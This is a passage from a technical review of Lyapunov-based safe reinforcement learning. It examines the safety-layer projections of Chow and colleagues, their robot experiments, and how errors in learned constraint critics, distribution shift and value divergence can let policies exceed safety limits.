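If the mixture of the two actions already lies in the half-space, λ is zero. If not, the solution lies on the boundary, where g·(a − a_B) = ε. Substituting the expression for a into this equation gives

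λ = max{ 0, [ (1 − η)·g·(a_θ − a_B) − ε ] / (g·g) }.

The 2019 version has no mixing weight (η = 0) and gives the solution as a_θ + λg. The sign should be a minus, as in the 2021 version. Since g points in the direction in which the constraint cost rises fastest, a plus would push an unsafe action further from the permitted set.

### A projection in two dimensions

Suppose a robot's action consists of a forward speed in metres per second and a turning rate in radians per second. The baseline's action is (0.5, 0), and the network outputs (0.9, 0.3). A wall is ahead, on the side the robot would turn towards, so the higher speed and the turn both raise the expected constraint cost, with g = (2, 1). The allowance ε is 0.1.

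The proposal differs from the baseline by (0.4, 0.3), so its estimated extra cost is 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.1, which is 1.0 over the limit. Since g·g = 5, λ is 1.0/5 = 0.2, and the layer returns (0.9, 0.3) − 0.2 × (2, 1) = (0.5, 0.1).

| Action | Speed, turning rate | Estimated extra constraint cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| Network's proposal | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.1 |
| Projected, η = 0 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.1 |
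| Projected, η = 0.5 | (0.52, 0.06) | 0.1 |
| 2019 formula with the plus sign | (1.3, 0.5) | 2.1 |

The plus sign doubles the excess over the allowance, from 1.0 to 2.0.

The two correct projections use the same estimated allowance, but the one with η = 0.5 stays closer to the baseline, where the linear estimate is more accurate. Suppose the true extra cost also includes a quadratic term equal to five times the squared distance from a_B. The true extra cost is then 0.15 for η = 0 and 0.12 for η = 0.5, so both exceed the allowance of 0.1 even though the critic and its gradient are exact.

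The closed form also does not account for the limits of the motors. If the robot could not turn more slowly than 0.2 radians per second in this situation, raising the projected rate to that value would break the condition again. Measuring the turning rate in degrees instead of radians would also change which action is closest, because "closest" refers to ordinary distance between actions.

Chow and colleagues derive the layer for deterministic policies, but in their experiments they use it to adjust the mean of Gaussian policies with a fixed variance. This extension is reasonable as long as Q_L is close to a quadratic function of the action, because the random noise then adds the same expected cost to the new policy as to the baseline, and the two amounts cancel. They would not cancel if the variance were learned, and Chow and colleagues leave that case to future work in the 2021 version.

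It is less clear which policy serves as the baseline after the first round. If it is the previous policy with its safety layer, every action depends on all the earlier safety layers, a problem that distillation solved for safe DPI. The pseudocode for action projection uses the current network as the baseline. If that means the network without its safety layer, nothing ensures that the baseline is feasible.

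If the baseline is infeasible, ε is negative. The half-space still contains permitted actions unless g is zero, but they may be far from the baseline's action. For example, if ε is −0.1 and g has a length of 0.01, the nearest permitted action is 10 units away. For infeasible policies, both versions of the paper also include a safeguard update that only lowers the constraint cost.

### Four algorithms and four simulated tasks

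Combining the two projections with the two policy gradient methods gives four algorithms.

| | Parameter projection | Action projection |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | SDDPG | SDDPG-a |
| PPO | SPPO | SPPO-a |

The pseudocode does not separate them as clearly as the text does, since the listing for parameter projection also ends with the safety layer.

Chow and colleagues test these algorithms in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many reinforcement learning researchers use. Three of the four tasks come from Achiam and colleagues.

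| Task | Goal | Constraint cost | Limit | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | A two-legged robot runs forward | 1 for each step with speed above 1 | 50 | 200 |
| Point-Circle | A point mass circles the origin at radius 15 | 1 for each step more than 2.5 to the left or right of the centre | 7 | 65 |
| Point-Gather | A point mass collects 2 apples among 8 bombs | Number of bombs collected | 4 for DDPG, 2 for PPO | 15 |
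| Ant-Gather | A four-legged robot collects 8 apples among 8 bombs | Number of bombs collected | 10 for DDPG, 5 for PPO | up to 500 |

These limits allow much unsafe behaviour. The cheetah may break its speed limit in a quarter of all steps. In Ant-Gather, the DDPG limit of 10 is higher than the number of bombs, so no policy can exceed it unless the simulator replaces collected bombs. The Gather tasks also subtract 10 or 20 points from the reward for each bomb, so even an unconstrained agent has a reason to avoid them.

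The separate limits for DDPG and PPO probably reflect what each algorithm could achieve, whereas in a real application the limit would depend on the harm. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* notes that the PPO versions can satisfy lower limits, while the DDPG versions tend to learn faster. It attributes DDPG's weaker control of the constraint to the replay buffer, whose data come from policies other than the current one.

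The comparison includes ordinary DDPG and PPO, and Lagrangian versions whose initial multiplier comes from a grid search. It does not include the original CPO, the main competitor. Chow and colleagues replace it with SPPO, one of their proposed algorithms, to avoid the computing time of the line search and to compare only methods that can train by ordinary backpropagation. SPPO lacks CPO's line search and the extra safety margin that Achiam and colleagues added to the constraint cost in all their main tests except Point-Gather. The experiments therefore compare action projection with parameter projection, but do not show whether either is better than CPO as published.

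Chow and colleagues report that, over 10 random seeds, the Lyapunov algorithms quickly brought the constraint cost below the limit and kept it there. The Lagrangian method's cost fluctuated around the limit, and the unconstrained methods exceeded it. In many cases, action projection learned faster than parameter projection and violated the limit less. The exception was Point-Circle, where the Lagrangian method with DDPG earned a much higher return than the Lyapunov algorithms but violated the limit more often. With PPO, it did about as well as they did on both measures.

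Chow and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately, searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, including whether to use the safeguard update. They then report the best setting for each, judged by return and a "certain degree of constraint satisfaction". This treats the algorithms equally, but the results are a poor guide to safety during a first training run, before anyone knows which settings work.

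### A robot in an office

The second experiment uses a Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms and can drive at 7 kilometres per hour. It has to reach a goal without a map and cannot see the goal at the start. It observes 64 noisy distance measurements from a laser scanner and the goal's relative position and velocity, for a total of 68 numbers. It trains in a simulator that runs at five steps per second and adds noise to both observations and actions. Each episode lasts 100 steps, or 20 seconds.

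The constraint cost is meant to measure the energy of collisions, so that the robot may brush against a wall but not ram it. Each step within a set distance of an obstacle adds the robot's speed divided by 100 to this cost, but kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Two contacts at half speed therefore add as much as one at full speed, although they involve half the energy.

The limit is 100, which does not fit the printed formula. Under that formula, a robot that drove at top speed and touched an obstacle at every step would accumulate only a few units. Chow and colleagues must have used a different scale in the experiments, so the limit cannot be converted into a physical amount of damage.

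An episode counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal before its total collision cost exceeds the limit. In 50 training runs, SDDPG and SDDPG-a had higher success rates than ordinary DDPG and the Lagrangian version. The unconstrained method often got closer to the goal but collided more.

All of the methods converged with an average constraint cost above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to function approximation error, the randomness of the problem and possibly an "overly conservative" limit. The limit alone would explain the result only if no policy could meet it, and neither version of the paper establishes whether one can. The 2019 version adds that satisfying constraints in real-world problems usually takes much more training data than maximising return. Another likely cause is that the robot senses only its surroundings. Two places with the same laser readings can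 have different risks beyond the next corner, but the constraint critic has to assign them the same value.

The policies still transferred fairly well. Chow and colleagues trained them on a 22 by 18 metre floor plan, with goals 5 to 10 metres away. They then tested them on a 60 by 47 metre floor plan, about seven times the area, with goals up to 15 metres away. Averaged over 100 tasks, all methods succeeded less often as the distance grew, but the two Lyapunov algorithms did better than the others and had lower collision costs.

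Finally, the SDDPG-a policy drove the physical robot through an office with narrow corridors and people walking around. It completed five repetitions of 12 tasks, 500 metres in total. The robot avoided furniture and people, and stopped several times when it found no clear path. Unlike in the simulator, it also wobbled, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor.

This is good evidence that the policy can work outside the simulator, but weaker evidence of safety, because 60 drives are too few to detect rare collisions. Even if all 60 had been collision-free, the chance of a collision could still be almost 5% per drive, at the 95% confidence level. Chow and colleagues did not run the other methods on the physical robot, so the test does not show whether the Lyapunov constraint was responsible for the result. Because the robot ran a policy that had finished training, the test provides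 no evidence about safety during learning.

### From "safe" to "near-safe"

Chow and colleagues weakened their claims between the two versions. The 2019 abstract of *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* describes problems in which the agent may interact with its environment only through "safe policies". In the abstract for the 2021 proceedings, they changed this to "near-safe policies". They also changed the description of the algorithms from "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction" at every update to "enforcing" it. In the conclusion, they replaced achieving safe learning with enforcing "near-safe learning".

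The 2021 version also adds that the algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" because they do not explicitly account for function approximation error, and that the same is true of CPO and similar methods. Its list of future work now includes theoretically sound safe learning without a model of the environment.

The revision did not correct the introduction, which still claims that both projections "guarantee safety at every policy update" if there is no function approximation error. Even with exact critics, the linear condition can permit an unsafe policy, as the A–B example and the curved cost in the projection example show. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this for parameter projection when they write that the errors from the Taylor expansions must also be small.

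"Near-safe" is more accurate than "safe", but neither version defines it numerically, so we cannot tell whether the navigation policies that finished training above the limit were near-safe or unsafe.

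## How errors in a learned Lyapunov function break the limit

When a critic is slightly wrong, the feasibility proof still gives a limit, but a weaker one. How much weaker depends on the size of the errors and how often the new policy encounters them.

### Adding up the errors of a run

Suppose a function L satisfies the Lyapunov condition for a new policy π only up to an error δ(x):

d(x) + γ · Σ_a π(a|x) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · L(x′) ≤ L(x) + δ(x).

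Here γ is the discount factor, and γ = 1 gives the undiscounted problem. At the start, the inequality reads

L(x0) ≥ d(x0) − δ(x0) + γ · E[L(x1)].

As in the exact proof, we can substitute the same inequality for L(x1), then for L(x2), and so on. Each substitution now brings in one more error. If L is never negative, we can drop what remains of it after the last step, which leaves

D_π(x0) ≤ L(x0) + E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · δ(x_t) ].

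(An exact constraint value is never negative, but a network's output can be, unless the designer clips it at zero.)

With an error of 0.05 at every step, the true constraint value of an undiscounted 200-step run can exceed L(x0) by 10 units. In the planning grid-world, which has runs of that length and a limit of 5, it could then reach 15. With γ = 0.99, the errors add up to at most 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 units.

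A small error in the critic can be as large as the whole allowance for change at each state. For the earlier baseline, which hits three obstacles in a 40-step run under a limit of five, that allowance is the constant auxiliary cost of 0.05. The critic's values are around 3, so an error of 0.05 is less than 2% of them, which is small for a neural network.

The bound becomes an equality for runs that end if δ(x) is the exact gap between the two sides of the condition, which is negative wherever the condition holds with slack. Errors of opposite sign then cancel, so noise that is too high as often as it is too low does little harm over a long run, while errors that tend to underestimate the cost add up.

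### What δ consists of

For safe DQN and safe DPI, one can split δ into two parts. Let L̂(x) be the average of the learned Q̂_L over the baseline's actions. Define the critic's residual as the true one-step target minus the estimate:

r(x,a) = d(x) + ε + γ · Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · L̂(x′) − Q̂_L(x,a).

A positive residual means that Q̂_L is too low. Let v(x) be the amount by which the policy that the agent actually runs exceeds the allowance in the estimated condition, so that (π − π_B) · Q̂_L = ε + v(x). Substituting both definitions into the left side of the Lyapunov condition gives

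δ(x) = v(x) + Σ_a π(a|x) · r(x,a).

The starting value adds nothing to the excess over the limit, because both algorithms set the constant ε′ so that the estimated L̂(x0) equals d0, however wrong the critics are. The excess is therefore at most the expected sum of v and r over a run.

Training the critics reduces the average square of these residuals over states and actions in the replay buffer, which come from earlier policies, whereas the bound sums the residuals over states and actions of the new policy. The squared loss also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, although only underestimates can lead the policy to exceed the limit.

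### A risk missing from the samples

The exact algorithm is given the probability that the canteen leads to the lunch queue, which is one in ten. A learning robot has to estimate this from its own trips. If it has tried the canteen ten times, the chance that it has never met the queue is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In that case, a critic that fits the ten trips perfectly predicts zero expected bumps in the canteen. The condition then permits the canteen every time, and the true constraint value is 1, twice the limit.

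If the baseline always takes the corridor, there are no trips through the canteen to learn from. A table would keep the canteen's initial value, which a designer could set high as a precaution. A network would output whatever value its weights, trained on other states, produce for the canteen.

### A harmful state at half its cost

A network trained on plenty of data can still make errors, because it may give a rare harmful state a value close to that of the harmless states it resembles. The A–B problem shows the effect. This calculation and the loading-bay example below are constructed illustrations, not results from the literature. "Long" leads to B with probability 0.1 and "short" with probability 0.5. B costs 1, and the limit is 0.3. Suppose the critic estimates the cost of B as 0.5.

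The baseline always takes "long", so its estimated constraint value is 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the estimated budget is 0.25 instead of 0.2. Put all of it on A, which was the best allocation in the exact problem. If the new policy takes "short" with probability p, the estimated condition is

0.4 · p · 0.5 ≤ 0.25.

It holds even for p = 1. The agent may therefore take "short" every time, and its true constraint value is 0.5.

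| Estimated cost of B | Slack on A | Largest permitted p | True constraint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |

An overestimate makes the agent take longer, while an underestimate of the same size makes it break the limit. A low estimate both enlarges the budget and makes each move towards B appear to use less of that budget.

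The error bound accounts for the whole violation. At B the condition fails by 0.5, and the new policy reaches B in half of its runs, which adds 0.25. At A the condition holds with 0.05 to spare, so the total is 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.5. Under the baseline, the same error at B would have added only 0.05, because the baseline rarely reaches B. The error also has little effect on the training loss. B makes up one in eleven of the baseline's state visits, so the error adds only 0.5²/11, or about 0.023, to the mean squared residual.

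The critic still ranks the two actions correctly. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on learning under constraints from a fixed dataset, points out that errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as the order of the actions is right, whereas an underestimate in a cost critic can make the policy unsafe. The Lyapunov condition depends only on differences in Q̂_L between actions at the same state, so an error shared by all those actions cancels, but an error in the size of the differences does not.

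After one round with the new policy, the agent reaches B in every second run and soon has enough data to correct the estimate, but it gets this data by exceeding the limit.

### Why the update favours underestimates

So far the error has arisen by chance, but the policy update makes such errors more likely to matter. The update minimizes task cost over the actions that the critic estimates to be safe enough. A fast but dangerous action enters this set only if the critic underestimates its constraint cost, and a fast, safe action can drop out if the critic overestimates it. Even a critic that is right on average therefore tends to underestimate the constraint costs of the actions that the update selects.

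The effect grows with the number of actions. Suppose the allowance at some state is 0.1, and each of twenty fast actions truly adds 0.2 to the expected constraint cost. A deterministic policy should choose none of them. Suppose also that the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each action then has a 16% chance of looking acceptable, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does is 97%. Among the actions that pass, the average estimate is about 0.15 too low. If this happened at each of 100 steps, the policy could exceed the limit by nearly 10 units even though the critic is unbiased.

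Errors in a real network are not independent, since similar actions have similar estimates, so the numbers would differ, but the errors would still be in the same direction. With continuous actions, the policy chooses among infinitely many alternatives, and gradient descent moves it towards those with favourable critic estimates. Trying the selected action corrects its estimate, but the next update then selects another action whose cost is still underestimated.

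The bias also spreads from state to state. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that temporal-difference learning uses the value at the next state in the training target for the current one, so an underestimated cost at one state lowers the targets for others. If selection makes the estimate 0.02 too low at each of 100 steps, the estimate at the start is 2 units too low. That is 40% of a limit of 5, and the algorithm treats it as unused budget.

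In experiments, the same paper found that SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, severely underestimated the cost and complied poorly with the limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated cost values as a key factor in violations during training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) attributes violations by methods that reuse old data to both biased cost estimates and exploration that does not account for cost.

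None of this evidence comes from safe DQN or the safety layer. But a low estimate makes an action more attractive in both Lagrangian and Lyapunov methods, so Lyapunov methods probably have the same bias.

### Old visits and new visits

An update that averages the condition over states the old policy visited, as parameter projection does, can break the limit even when the values are exact. Suppose a robot starts at a junction. Its baseline policy turns into a loading bay in one run out of 100 and otherwise finishes by another route. In the bay, the baseline drives slowly and hits nothing, so its constraint value is zero in every state. Driving through the bay at full speed causes a collision with a constraint cost of 10. The limit is 0.5.

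An update now changes the policy at both places, so that the robot always enters the bay and always drives through at full speed. The averaged condition weights the change in expected constraint cost at each state by how often the old policy visits that state. Each change is calculated as if the robot went back to the old policy after that state.

| State | Change in expected cost | Visits per run, old | Visits per run, new | Weighted by old visits | Weighted by new visits |
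|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bay | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Entering the bay appears to add nothing to the constraint value because it added nothing under the old policy. Speeding in the bay appears to add little because the robot rarely went there. The estimated rise is 0.1, well within the limit, but the true constraint value is 10.

The update fails when each state is checked separately. With a constant auxiliary cost, ε is 0.5/1.01, or about 0.495. At the bay, full speed leads to a state that needs an allowance of 10.495, so the condition lets the robot choose full speed with a probability of at most 4.7%. The robot may still enter the bay every time it is at the junction. The resulting policy has a constraint value of 0.47, so the exact Lyapunov condition keeps the policy within the limit without restricting how much it changes.

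Safe DPI can still miss the bay because it checks only sampled states. The bay accounts for about 1% of the baseline's visits, so 28% of batches of 128 states do not include it. After training on such a batch, the network's behaviour in the bay depends on what it has learned from other states. A larger replay buffer is more likely to contain the bay, but the bay's share of the data still depends on how often past policies went there. This mismatch between the states in the data and the states the new policy visits is called *distribution shift*.

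### Imitation and linearisation

The v(x) part of δ comes from the policy, not the critic. It is zero or negative if the agent follows the linear program's solutions exactly. A distilled network only approximates those solutions, and we can calculate how close the approximation has to be.

The total variation distance between two action distributions is at most √(2·D_JS), where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence that the training minimises. The violation v(x) is at most this distance multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest Q̂_L at that state. Suppose that difference is 1, about one extra obstacle, and the average loss is 0.00125. The average distance and the average violation per step can then each be as large as 0.05. Over 100 steps this allows an excess of 5 units, so with a limit of 5 the total could reach 10. Reducing the excess to 0.5 requires a loss 100 times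 smaller, because the bound on the distance is proportional to the square root of the loss.

This calculation is still optimistic. In Chow and colleagues' distillation algorithm, the training states come from runs of the baseline, so a low average loss does not guarantee a low loss in states that the new policy reaches more often. The linear programs' solutions can also switch abruptly between actions in neighbouring cells, and a small network tends to smooth out these switches.

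Linearisation in the safety layer adds to v(x). In the projection example with a curved cost, the projected action exceeded its allowance by 0.05, or by 0.02 with the mixing weight that kept it closer to the baseline. If repeated at every step of a 100-step navigation episode, these excesses add up to 5 and 2 units. The excess grows with the square of the distance from the baseline's action, so halving that distance reduces the excess to a quarter.

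### When the baseline is already over the limit

Any of these errors can make a feasible baseline policy infeasible after an update, so the next round starts from a policy that violates the proof's last premise. If the critic's estimate reflects the violation, the auxiliary cost becomes negative, as it did for the random starting policy in the grid-world. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* states that its algorithms cannot recover from such a step automatically, so it adds a safeguard update.

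The error is worse if the critic's estimate is below the limit when the true cost is above it. Suppose the limit is 5, a run lasts 40 steps, and the baseline's true cost is 6 but the critic estimates 4. The correct auxiliary cost would be −0.025 per step, which requires the policy to reduce its cost. The algorithm instead calculates +0.025, which permits more risk.

Each round constructs a new function with L̂(x0) = d0, and the error bound for the next policy contains only that round's δ, so violations do not accumulate merely because the rounds are repeated. The policy can return to within the limit if the critic becomes accurate again, but a lasting bias in the critic will cause further violations.

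### What small steps guarantee

A natural objection to much of this is that the loading-bay update changed the policy completely at two places in one round, which no sensible training algorithm would do. If an update raises the robot's probability of entering the bay by a and makes it speed there with probability b, the averaged condition predicts a constraint value of 0.1·b. The true value is (0.01 + a)·10·b, so the prediction is too low by 10·a·b. This error is 9.9 for the original update. It falls to 0.1 when a and b are both 0.1, and to 0.001 when both are 0.01. Making both changes ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller, and the agent can measure the new constraint value before its next update.

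A limit on the KL divergence between successive policies keeps each update small. A limit of 0.01, for example, would have ruled out the loading-bay update, because the change at the junction alone gives a divergence of about 4.6.

Achiam and colleagues turn this idea into a general bound. Let A(x,a) be the change in expected constraint cost if the agent takes action a once at x and follows the old policy afterwards. The rise in the constraint value from the old policy to the new one is exactly the sum of A over a run of the *new* policy, with later steps discounted. CPO replaces the new policy's visits with the old ones, which makes the quantity easy to estimate from existing data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on the same framework, notes that such a substitute has the right value and the right gradient at the old policy, but need not match the truth further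 away. Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most

2γ · A_max · D̄_TV / (1 − γ)²,

where D̄_TV is the total variation distance between the policies, averaged over the old visits, and A_max is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average of A under the new policy. If κ is the permitted average KL divergence, D̄_TV is at most √(κ/2), which gives the bound for CPO from the previous section, an excess of at most √(2κ) · γ · A_max / (1 − γ)².

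For γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900. With κ = 0.01, the bound allows an excess of 1,400 · A_max. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The bound is therefore uninformative once A_max exceeds about 0.07, which happens if the new policy's choice at even one state adds more than about 7% of the cost of a single unsafe step.

| γ | Largest possible total cost | Excess allowed, κ = 0.01 | A_max at which the excess reaches that total |
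|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7 · A_max | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 · A_max | 0.07 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000 · A_max | 0.007 |

The bound gets much weaker as the horizon grows. *ACPO* (2023) finds that it becomes trivial in the limit, where the constraint applies to the long-run average cost per step, and derives a different bound that depends on how the policy's Markov chain mixes.

To keep the excess within 1 unit at γ = 0.99 with A_max = 0.1, κ has to be about 0.0000005, which is about 20,000 times smaller than 0.01. This estimate is too pessimistic if the policy changes only slightly at every state, because A_max then shrinks along with the step. If the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most τ at every state, and the choice of a single action changes the expected cost by at most 1, then A_max is at most τ and the excess is at most 19,800 · τ². That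 is about 2 units for τ = 0.01 and 0.02 units for τ = 0.001. The bound is therefore informative for short horizons, for harms to which no single decision adds much, and for steps that are small at every state. Limiting the average KL divergence does not ensure that steps are small at every state, because a large change at a rarely visited state hardly affects the average.

For undiscounted runs, Chow and colleagues prove a similar bound on the task cost in their appendix, and the same argument applies to the constraint cost. The error is at most 2 · A_max · T̄ times the expected sum of the total variation distances over a run of the old policy. In the loading-bay example, where the longest run has three steps, the original update gives a bound of 60, which is useless because no run can cost more than 10. With a = b = 0.01, the bound is 0.006, close enough to the true error of 0.001 to be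 useful.

All these bounds take the old policy's constraint values as exact. They limit the damage from distribution shift, but not from a critic that is wrong about the old policy in the first place. One can combine the two by applying the same argument to δ. If δ̄ is the average of δ(x) over the old visits and δ_max its largest absolute value, then

E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · δ(x_t) ] ≤ δ̄/(1 − γ) + 2γ · δ_max · D̄_TV / (1 − γ)².

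If γ is 0.99, the average error is 0.001, the largest error is 0.5 and the average total variation distance is 0.001, then the average error contributes 0.1 units to the possible excess and the shift contributes up to 9.9. Nearly all of the possible excess therefore comes from large errors at states that the old policy seldom visited. Whether data can bound δ at those states is a separate question.

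In practice, small steps also give new data time to correct the critic's errors, a benefit that the bounds don't include. In the A–B problem with B estimated at half its cost, suppose the probability of "short" can rise by at most 0.05 per round. The policy then needs more than ten rounds to cross the limit, and it visits B more often each round. If the estimate is low because of a lack of data, these visits can correct it in time. But if the cause is selection, or a network too small to distinguish B from its harmless neighbours, the probability of "short" keeps rising past 0.5 and the small steps only delay the violation.

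## What can be proved about a learned constraint value

In the bound on the violation, δ(x) is the amount by which the Lyapunov condition fails at state x. With an upper limit on δ at every state, an agent could reserve part of its allowance for the error and stay feasible. It can compute such a limit from its own data in a finite problem, but generally not when states share parameters, unless the problem has a special structure.

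### Counting visits in a table

Suppose an agent has taken action a in state x on n occasions, and V is a fixed function of the next state with values between 0 and M. The agent estimates the expected value of V by its average over the n visits. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the error. With probability at least 1 − p, the average is too low by at most

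M · √( ln(1/p) / (2n) ).

For example, suppose we know that the lunch queue causes the delivery robot ten bumps, but not how often the canteen leads to the queue. After ten trips without a queue, the estimated number of bumps per trip is zero, but at 95% confidence the expected number could be as high as 10 · √(3.0/20), or about 3.9. If the robot plans with 3.9 and puts all its slack at the lift, the Lyapunov condition limits the probability of choosing the canteen to at most 0.5/3.9, or 13%. The true value is 1, so this policy causes an average of 0.13 bumps per run and is feasible. After 1,000 trips with an average of one bump, the upper bound is 1.39 and the permitted probability rises to 36%. Reducing the margin of error to 0.1 takes about 15,000 trips.

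A critic needs more data than this, because V is itself an estimate from the same visits. The bound must therefore hold for every function V that the data might produce. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, use the following error bound for tables:

c · H · √( |X| · log(|X||A|T/p) / (n(x,a) + 1) ).

Here H is the length of an episode, |X| the number of states, |A| the number of actions, T the total number of steps so far planned for learning, and c a constant. The factor √|X| is the price of covering all functions V at once. It is 25 for the 25 × 25 grid and 625 for the same grid with two vehicles. For the same error at one state-action pair, the agent therefore needs about 625 times as many visits with two vehicles as with one, and there are 2,500 times as many pairs. (If the agent knows that each move can reach only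 a few neighbouring cells, it can count those instead of all states.)

A pair that the agent has never tried has n = 0 and gets the largest bound. The table is useful for safety because it shows where the agent lacks data. The agent can add up the bounds along a run of the proposed policy and reject the policy if the total is too large.

### What goes wrong with shared parameters

A neural network has no such counter. Even if it fits the true value perfectly at all other states, its error could be any size in a loading bay that the robot has never entered. Bounding that error requires an assumption about how the true value varies from state to state.

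More data does not help if the network cannot represent the true value. Suppose two doorways look identical to a robot's laser scanner. The first leads to an empty room, and the second to a room where the robot collides with something, which incurs a constraint cost of 10. If the old policy uses the first doorway in 99 runs out of 100, the best fit for both is 0.1. As data accumulates, the estimate converges to 0.1 and its statistical uncertainty vanishes, but the error at the second doorway remains 9.9. A new policy that always uses the second doorway has a constraint value of 10.

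Even with plenty of data and a suitable function class, the training method can fail. The critics in safe DQN *bootstrap*, meaning each state's training target includes the critic's own estimate at the next state. In their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and data from another policy the "deadly triad" because it can make the estimates grow without bound.

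### Two states with a true cost of zero

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the problem with an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The first state leads to the second, and in the simplest version the second leads back to itself forever. Every cost is zero, so both true values are zero. The critic has a single weight w and estimates w for the first state and 2w for the second. Setting w = 0 is therefore exactly right.

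At the first state, the target is γ · 2w and the estimate is w. With step size α, one update changes the weight by

α · (2γ − 1) · w.

If γ is 0.99, each update adds 0.98αw to w. The update moves the estimate at the first state towards its target, but the target also moves, about twice as far, because it depends on the same weight. With α = 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.098. Starting from w = 1, the weight exceeds 11,000 after 100 updates.

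An update at the second state has the opposite effect. Its target is 2γw, its estimate is 2w, and its feature doubles the step, so the change is 4α(γ − 1)w, or −0.04αw. It takes about 24 of these updates to undo one update at the first state, so whether w grows or shrinks depends on how often the agent updates each state.

| Data used for updates | Total change in w, for small α | Result |
|---|---|---|
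| First state only | +0.98αw | Diverges |
| Each state once | +0.94αw | Diverges |
| A run of 100 steps: first state once, second state 99 times | −2.98αw | Converges to zero |

The run in the last row uses on-policy data, meaning that states appear as often as the policy under evaluation visits them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that this kind of learning converges with on-policy data and linear features, but data from another policy can make it diverge. The data in a replay buffer are not on-policy. When a constraint critic diverges, the direction depends on chance. If w starts at 1, the critic predicts enormous harm and the agent becomes too cautious. If w starts at −1, the critic predicts large negative costs, which would make the second state look very attractive.

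Safe DQN computes its targets from periodically refreshed copies of the critics. In the two-state example, these copies slow the divergence but do not stop it, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out. If the agent trains fully on the first state between refreshes, w settles at 1.98 times its old value each time. A richer function class does help. With one more learnable parameter, the estimates grow at first but then return to zero.

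Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how common this is with neural networks by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three repetitions of each. Rewards and discounting kept every true value between −100 and 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates outside this range, while versions that used a separate target network were the most stable. No run diverged without limit, and estimates that rose above a million often came back below 100 later.

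This is reassuring for an agent that only has to play well at the end of training, but an agent that must be safe throughout also uses the critic while its estimates are wrong. The experiments measured task values, so they do not show how often constraint critics behave this way.

*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient and emphatic temporal-difference learning as the two main solutions to this divergence when evaluating a policy. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) finds that keeping the new policy close to the data can prevent divergence in neural networks. Even if a critic converges, its value estimates for a new policy can still be wrong.

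### Good features can still require too much data

Could a better algorithm evaluate a new policy accurately from old data? Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do so with a reasonable amount of data. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent knows m features of each state and action, and for every policy the true value is exactly a weighted sum of these features.
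- The data cover all directions in the space of features as evenly as possible.
- The agent receives a fixed set of independent samples and cannot collect more.

The first two would be enough in ordinary supervised learning, and they are far more than we can expect of a neural network critic. Even so, for any algorithm there is an H-step problem where it needs on the order of (m/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability.

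When m = 8, for example, each step of the construction has four ordinary states and one special state. For the first of two actions, the ordinary states' feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The special state's feature vector is half their sum, so if each ordinary state has value v, the special state has value 4v/2 = 2v. The first action leads from any state to the special state of the next step, so values double with each step back from the end. The policy under evaluation starts in a special state, but the data contain only ordinary states.

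At the last step, the reward in the ordinary states is randomly +1 or −1, with an average of either zero or 2^(−H). The policy's value at the start is 0 if the average is zero and 1 if it is 2^(−H), and the data differ only in this average. Telling the two cases apart takes about 4^H samples, which is a million for 10 steps and a trillion for 20.

Constraint costs are never negative. Wang and colleagues do not treat this case separately, but a small change to their construction covers it. In the changed version, the ordinary states at the last step either have a cost of 1 with probability 2^(−H) or always have a cost of 0. In the first case, the agent needs about 2^H samples to see a single nonzero cost, so the number of samples required is still exponential in H.

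The 20-step problem has only 100 states, and the special states' rewards are not random, so running the policy once would reveal its value exactly. Wang and colleagues also note that samples from the policy itself can reduce the amount of data needed from exponential to polynomial, but a safe agent has to judge a new policy before running it.

They give two conditions under which old data are sufficient. One is that the new policy's features stay close to those in the data at every step. Their error bound contains a product of factors C_h ≥ 1, one for the mismatch at each step h. With C_h = 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the product is about 13,800, so the features must stay very close for the bound to be useful over a long run.

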